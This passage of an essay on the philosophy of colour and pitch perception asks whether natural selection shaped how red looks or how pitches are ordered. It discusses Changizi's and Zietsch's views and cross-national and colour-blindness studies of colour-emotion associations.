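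Changizi thinks colours have such connections too. Orange requires both red and yellow, red is the opposite of green, and because colour vision evolved for reading skin, colours are also linked to moods, health and likely behaviour. Purple is a mixture of red and blue, but it may also mean that a man is enraged and about to throw a punch. Changizi proposes that the whole set of links determines how a colour looks. If so, two people with the same links would have the same felt qualities, and Dawkins's bat could not hear red unless its moths had all the links that red has for us.

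If Changizi is right, selection shaped the look of red by shaping red's links. But a capuchin with exchanged colours would have those links too. Ripe figs would cause a brain state in it that leads to appetite and attention, as in other capuchins, and the disagreement is about whether that state must therefore look red. Changizi's argument depends on the claim that nothing could have all of red's links and look different. Evidence about skin and cones can show that the links exist, but it can't establish that claim.

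The men in the hue-rotating goggles provide a small test. They partly regained their enjoyment of oddly coloured food while tomatoes still looked blue to them. Changizi could reply, as a functionalist would, that most of the network had not changed.

He also says that the links between colours and our mental lives are "not arbitrary or learned". The largest relevant survey, *Universal Patterns in Color-Emotion Associations Are Further Shaped by Linguistic and Geographic Proximity* (Jonauskaite, Abu-Akel and colleagues, 2020), asked 4,598 people in 30 nations, speaking 22 languages, which of 20 emotions they associated with each of 12 colour words. The researchers calculated how often people in each nation chose each colour-emotion pair, then compared the pattern with that of the other 29 nations combined. The correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match, and ranged from 0.68 for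 Egypt to 0.94 for Spain. People associated red with both love and anger, black with sadness, fear and hate, and yellow with joy.

Some associations varied by country. People in China linked white with sadness as well as relief, and Greeks linked purple with sadness, probably because people in each country wear those colours in mourning. Egyptians did not connect yellow with joy. Answers were more similar between nations that were close together or had related languages. A computer program given one person's answers could pick the right nation out of 30 about 34% of the time, compared with 10% if it had always guessed the nation with the most participants.

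Learning could explain the agreement as easily as inheritance could. People everywhere see that angry faces redden, blood is red and nights are dark, so they could learn the same associations. They can also pick up associations from books, films and the internet, and nearly all the participants could read and go online. The survey used colour words, so it shows what people think of when they read "red", not what they feel when they see the colour.

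A later experiment makes learning look even more likely. In *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness*, Jonauskaite, Camenzind and colleagues (2021) gave the same task to 64 men with red-green colour blindness and 66 men without it, all in Switzerland. Some saw colour names and others saw coloured patches. The two groups' answers correlated at 0.82 for the names and 0.80 for the patches, and men with more severe colour blindness answered much like those with mild forms. Since the colour-blind men had never seen red and green as most people do, they had probably learned many of their associations from other people. Men with ordinary vision might still have some inborn associations, but agreement in a survey like this isn't good evidence for them.

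Better evidence would come from animals or infants that had no chance to learn. Dennett mentions that most primates raised in captivity loathe the first snake they see, although bonobos in one laboratory showed no sign of this. So an inborn emotional response to a sight is possible, but nobody has shown that the apparent warmth of red or people's responses to particular colours are inborn. Even if the links are learned, Changizi could still be right that they make up a colour's look. Each person's experience would then have determined that look, and selection would have provided only the ability to learn.

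### High notes and low notes

Zietsch, whose theory is that people learn to find pain unpleasant, also points out that people can put simple sounds in order of wavelength by listening to them. The wavelength gets shorter as the pitch rises, from about 1.3 metres for middle C to about 1.2 for the D above it. But someone who knew nothing about light couldn't put purple, red and green in order of wavelength by looking at them. Zietsch notes that this difference fits what mattered to our ancestors. Large animals tend to make sounds with longer wavelengths, so hearing pitch in order gives a clue to the size of a rival or predator. The wavelength of light isn't regularly connected with danger in this way.

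The difference affects how many swaps keep neighbours together. There are 720 ways to reassign the felt qualities of six notes among themselves (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), but only two keep neighbouring notes next to each other, the original order and its reverse. Six equally spaced hues form a circle, so 12 ways keep neighbours together, because the circle can start at any of six places and run in either direction. This may be partly why philosophers tell stories about swapped colours and not swapped pitches. Real colours aren't equally spaced, so fewer swaps would go unnoticed.

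Selection may have produced this contrast, but it need not have favoured it directly. The inner ear sorts sounds by frequency along a membrane, with neighbouring frequencies at neighbouring places, whereas the eye compares the signals of three kinds of cone. The way each organ works could be enough to give its sensations their structure. Zietsch himself attributes the order of pitches to learning during development, not to adaptation. His reason is the same one he gives for rejecting an adaptive explanation of pain: survival depends on how the brain treats the sounds, and it could treat them as ordered however they felt.

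Even the order of pitches leaves open which end of the scale sounds which way. To someone who heard the scale reversed, thunder would sound the way a whistle sounds to us. She would still call it low, because people use that word for thunder, and it would still make her think of something big.

So the evolutionary reply holds only for which stimuli produce which felt qualities, and for how those qualities resemble or differ from one another. Selection has very probably influenced which lights we can tell apart, and so which look alike and which look different. If each brain state has a fixed felt quality, selection can also change which quality a particular stimulus produces. Dennett gives an example from taste. The chemical phenol-thio-urea is bitter to some people and tasteless to others, depending on their genes. If it became a dangerous poison in food, and those who could taste it left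 more children, after enough generations it would taste bitter to everyone. Selection would have done this by connecting the chemical to a brain state that already went with bitterness.

The stronger version, on which selection chose the look of red itself, requires one of two further claims. The first, which Changizi and Dennett hold in different ways, is that a colour's look consists of its links and effects. The second is that the look makes creatures behave in a certain way because of what it is like, as Mørch believes about pain. This is harder to accept for colours than for pain, because a monkey may reach for a red fruit and keep away from a red snake. It is difficult to see what the look of red would make an animal do.
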